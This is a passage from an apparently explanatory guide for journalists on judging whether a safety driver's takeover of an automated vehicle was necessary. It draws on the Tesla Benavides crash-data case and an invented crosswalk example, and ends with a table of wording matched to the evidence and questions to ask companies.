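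McGee's own statements were also useful. He told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking," and said he had dropped his phone. This is strong evidence because he said it shortly after the crash and it was against his interest. But he also told police that he had hit the brakes as soon as he sat up, while according to the court he did not brake before impact, so even an honest driver's account can be wrong about the last second.

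#### Why it mattered

In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that Tesla had negligently failed to find the data, but she did not find enough evidence that it had withheld the data deliberately. She ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data, but refused to decide the case against Tesla as a punishment.

That August, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) gives the award as $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The missing data may have influenced the jury, but nobody knows how much. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions the suggestions of deleted data when discussing the punitive damages, and Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that the judge should not have admitted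 evidence about the dispute.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Mishra reported. Tesla has appealed, blaming McGee's recklessness rather than any defect in the car, according to Curley (2026) in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

The case shows that a company can sincerely say it has no data and still be wrong. A reporter who gets that answer should ask where the company searched, whether the vehicle had uploaded anything and who has the vehicle's computers now. Such data may be harder for outsiders to recover in future. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened its controls and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today.

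### An invented case, from first statement to verdict

In this invented case, a test vehicle with a safety driver aboard stopped sharply before a crosswalk on a dry October evening, and the driver behind ran into it and hurt her neck. Harm here means a collision with anyone, including the pedestrian who was crossing.

The company issued a statement the next day: "Our operator took over as a precaution, and another driver then hit our vehicle." This is reasonable evidence that a person took over. But "precaution" describes a motive and doesn't show what the ADS would have done, so for now the verdict is "cannot be determined".

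In a shop's security video, the test vehicle covers the 15 metres between two lamp posts in 40 frames, at 30 frames a second, so it was travelling at about 25 mph. A pedestrian steps into the road, and the vehicle brakes hard and stops 13 metres short of her path. Stopping that far away looks overcautious, but the video doesn't show whether the software or the human driver braked. A witness insists that the car "stopped by itself", but she couldn't have known that from the pavement.

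Two weeks later, the police release the emergency call. In it, the safety driver says, "It wasn't slowing, so I hit the brakes." That is good evidence of why he braked, because he said it within a minute of the crash. But he couldn't know whether the vehicle was about to slow.

The company then agrees to share part of the control log. The ADS was holding 25 mph when the safety driver pressed the brake, 22 metres from the pedestrian's path. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the vehicle needed 9 metres to stop, so the ADS still had more than a second in which to start braking. If it had never braked, it would have reached the pedestrian's path in 2 seconds, while she was in front of it. The case still can't be determined, because the ADS could have stopped in time or hit her.

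The company also shares the result of a simulation. In it, the ADS starts to brake 0.4 seconds after the moment of the takeover, slows at 4 metres per second squared and stops 2 metres short of the pedestrian's path. The car behind also has time to stop. The provisional verdict is now that the takeover was unnecessary and harmful, because it led to an injury that the ADS would have avoided.

Ten months later, the injured driver sues the company over the sudden braking, and the company argues that its operator had to brake. Its court filing includes the settings of the earlier simulation, which used software released two weeks after the crash. The filing also includes the path the ADS had planned that night. The ADS had detected the pedestrian but predicted that she would wait at the kerb, and planned to continue through the crosswalk at 25 mph.

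The company has now rerun the simulation with the software that was driving that night. This time, the ADS doesn't start to brake until 1.3 seconds after the moment of the takeover, and hits the pedestrian at about 10 mph. This reverses the provisional verdict.

The new result helps the company's defence, so it needs checking. The injured driver's expert, whose client would benefit from the opposite result, repeats the simulation 20 times with slightly different braking delays and walking speeds. The vehicle hits the pedestrian in 17 of them. This 85% rate depends on the range of values the expert chose, so it isn't an exact estimate of the true probability. But both sides' simulations now support the same conclusion, which also agrees with the planned path, so the final verdict is "necessary".

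How hard the safety driver braked is a separate question. If he had braked at 4 metres per second squared, he would have stopped about 6 metres short of the pedestrian's path, and the car behind might not have hit his. He may have braked harder than necessary, but he had very little time to judge how hard to brake.

This could have been a missed intervention if the facts had been different. Suppose the log showed that the operator first braked 5 metres from the pedestrian, too late to stop, and the video showed her walking towards the lane in plain view for four seconds. An attentive driver at 25 mph needs about 2.3 seconds of warning to stop in time. The company could still have truthfully said that its operator took over.

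### Wording that matches the evidence

The table gives wording for each of the five verdicts. The first row matches the end of the invented case, and the others assume different evidence.

| Verdict | Wording that fits | Wording that overstates |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | "Simulations by both sides suggest that the vehicle would probably have hit the pedestrian if the safety driver had not braked." | "The safety driver saved the pedestrian's life." |
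| Unnecessary | "The company's simulation, which nobody outside the company has checked, found that the vehicle would have stopped in time." | "The safety driver panicked." |
| Missed | "The pedestrian was in view for about four seconds, and an attentive driver would have needed about 2.3 seconds to stop." | "The safety driver did nothing," when the crash report simply doesn't mention an attempt to act. |
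| Harmful | "The safety driver's braking led to a collision that the automated system would probably have avoided, according to the company's simulation." | "Human error caused the crash." |
| Cannot be determined | "The safety driver took over, but the company has not released the data that would show whether the vehicle would have stopped." | "There is no evidence that the vehicle was at fault." |

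Some of the overstated sentences could be true, but they need more evidence. For example, saying that a safety driver saved a life requires evidence that the collision would have been fatal, and at 10 mph it probably wouldn't have been.

The word "prevented" also implies that we know what would have happened without the intervention. If the only evidence is that someone braked and no collision followed, it is safer to write just that. "The system disengaged" could also mislead readers into thinking that the software disengaged itself when in fact a person took over. A company's phrase such as "as a precaution" belongs in quotation marks, attributed to the company by name.

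Electrek (2025) overstated the evidence in the Benavides case when it wrote that Tesla "was undeniably covering up for Autopilot". The plaintiffs' lawyers believed that Tesla had acted intentionally, and an engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone had probably deleted the server copy. But the judge had reviewed the dispute and wasn't persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. It would be more accurate to write that Tesla failed to hand over crash data that was on its own servers, and that a judge attributed this failure to negligence.

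### Questions to put to the company

1. What was controlling the steering, speed and braking during the 30 seconds before the incident, and who or what changed that first?
2. What had the vehicle detected, and what path had it planned, at the moment of the takeover?
3. Which software version was driving, and which version did you simulate?
4. Which harms did the simulation look for, how did you assume other people would react, and how much did the results vary?
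5. Did remote staff exchange any messages with the vehicle, and what were the contents and times?
6. What do your instructions tell operators about when to take over, and how long had this one been on shift?
7. Have you preserved all the recordings, including cabin video, and will you let an independent engineer examine them?

A refusal to answer doesn't show that the vehicle was at fault. The company may be protecting the privacy of people in the video or following its lawyers' advice. If the NTSB is investigating, the company may need the agency's permission to release information. Unreleased data can also help the company, as Tesla's lawyer said of the snapshot.

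But a refusal leaves the company's account unconfirmed. If a company says that its simulation cleared the vehicle but won't say which software it ran, the simulation deserves little weight. A reporter should also make clear whether the company said that it doesn't have the data or that it won't release it. Unless other evidence settles the case, the verdict remains "cannot be determined".
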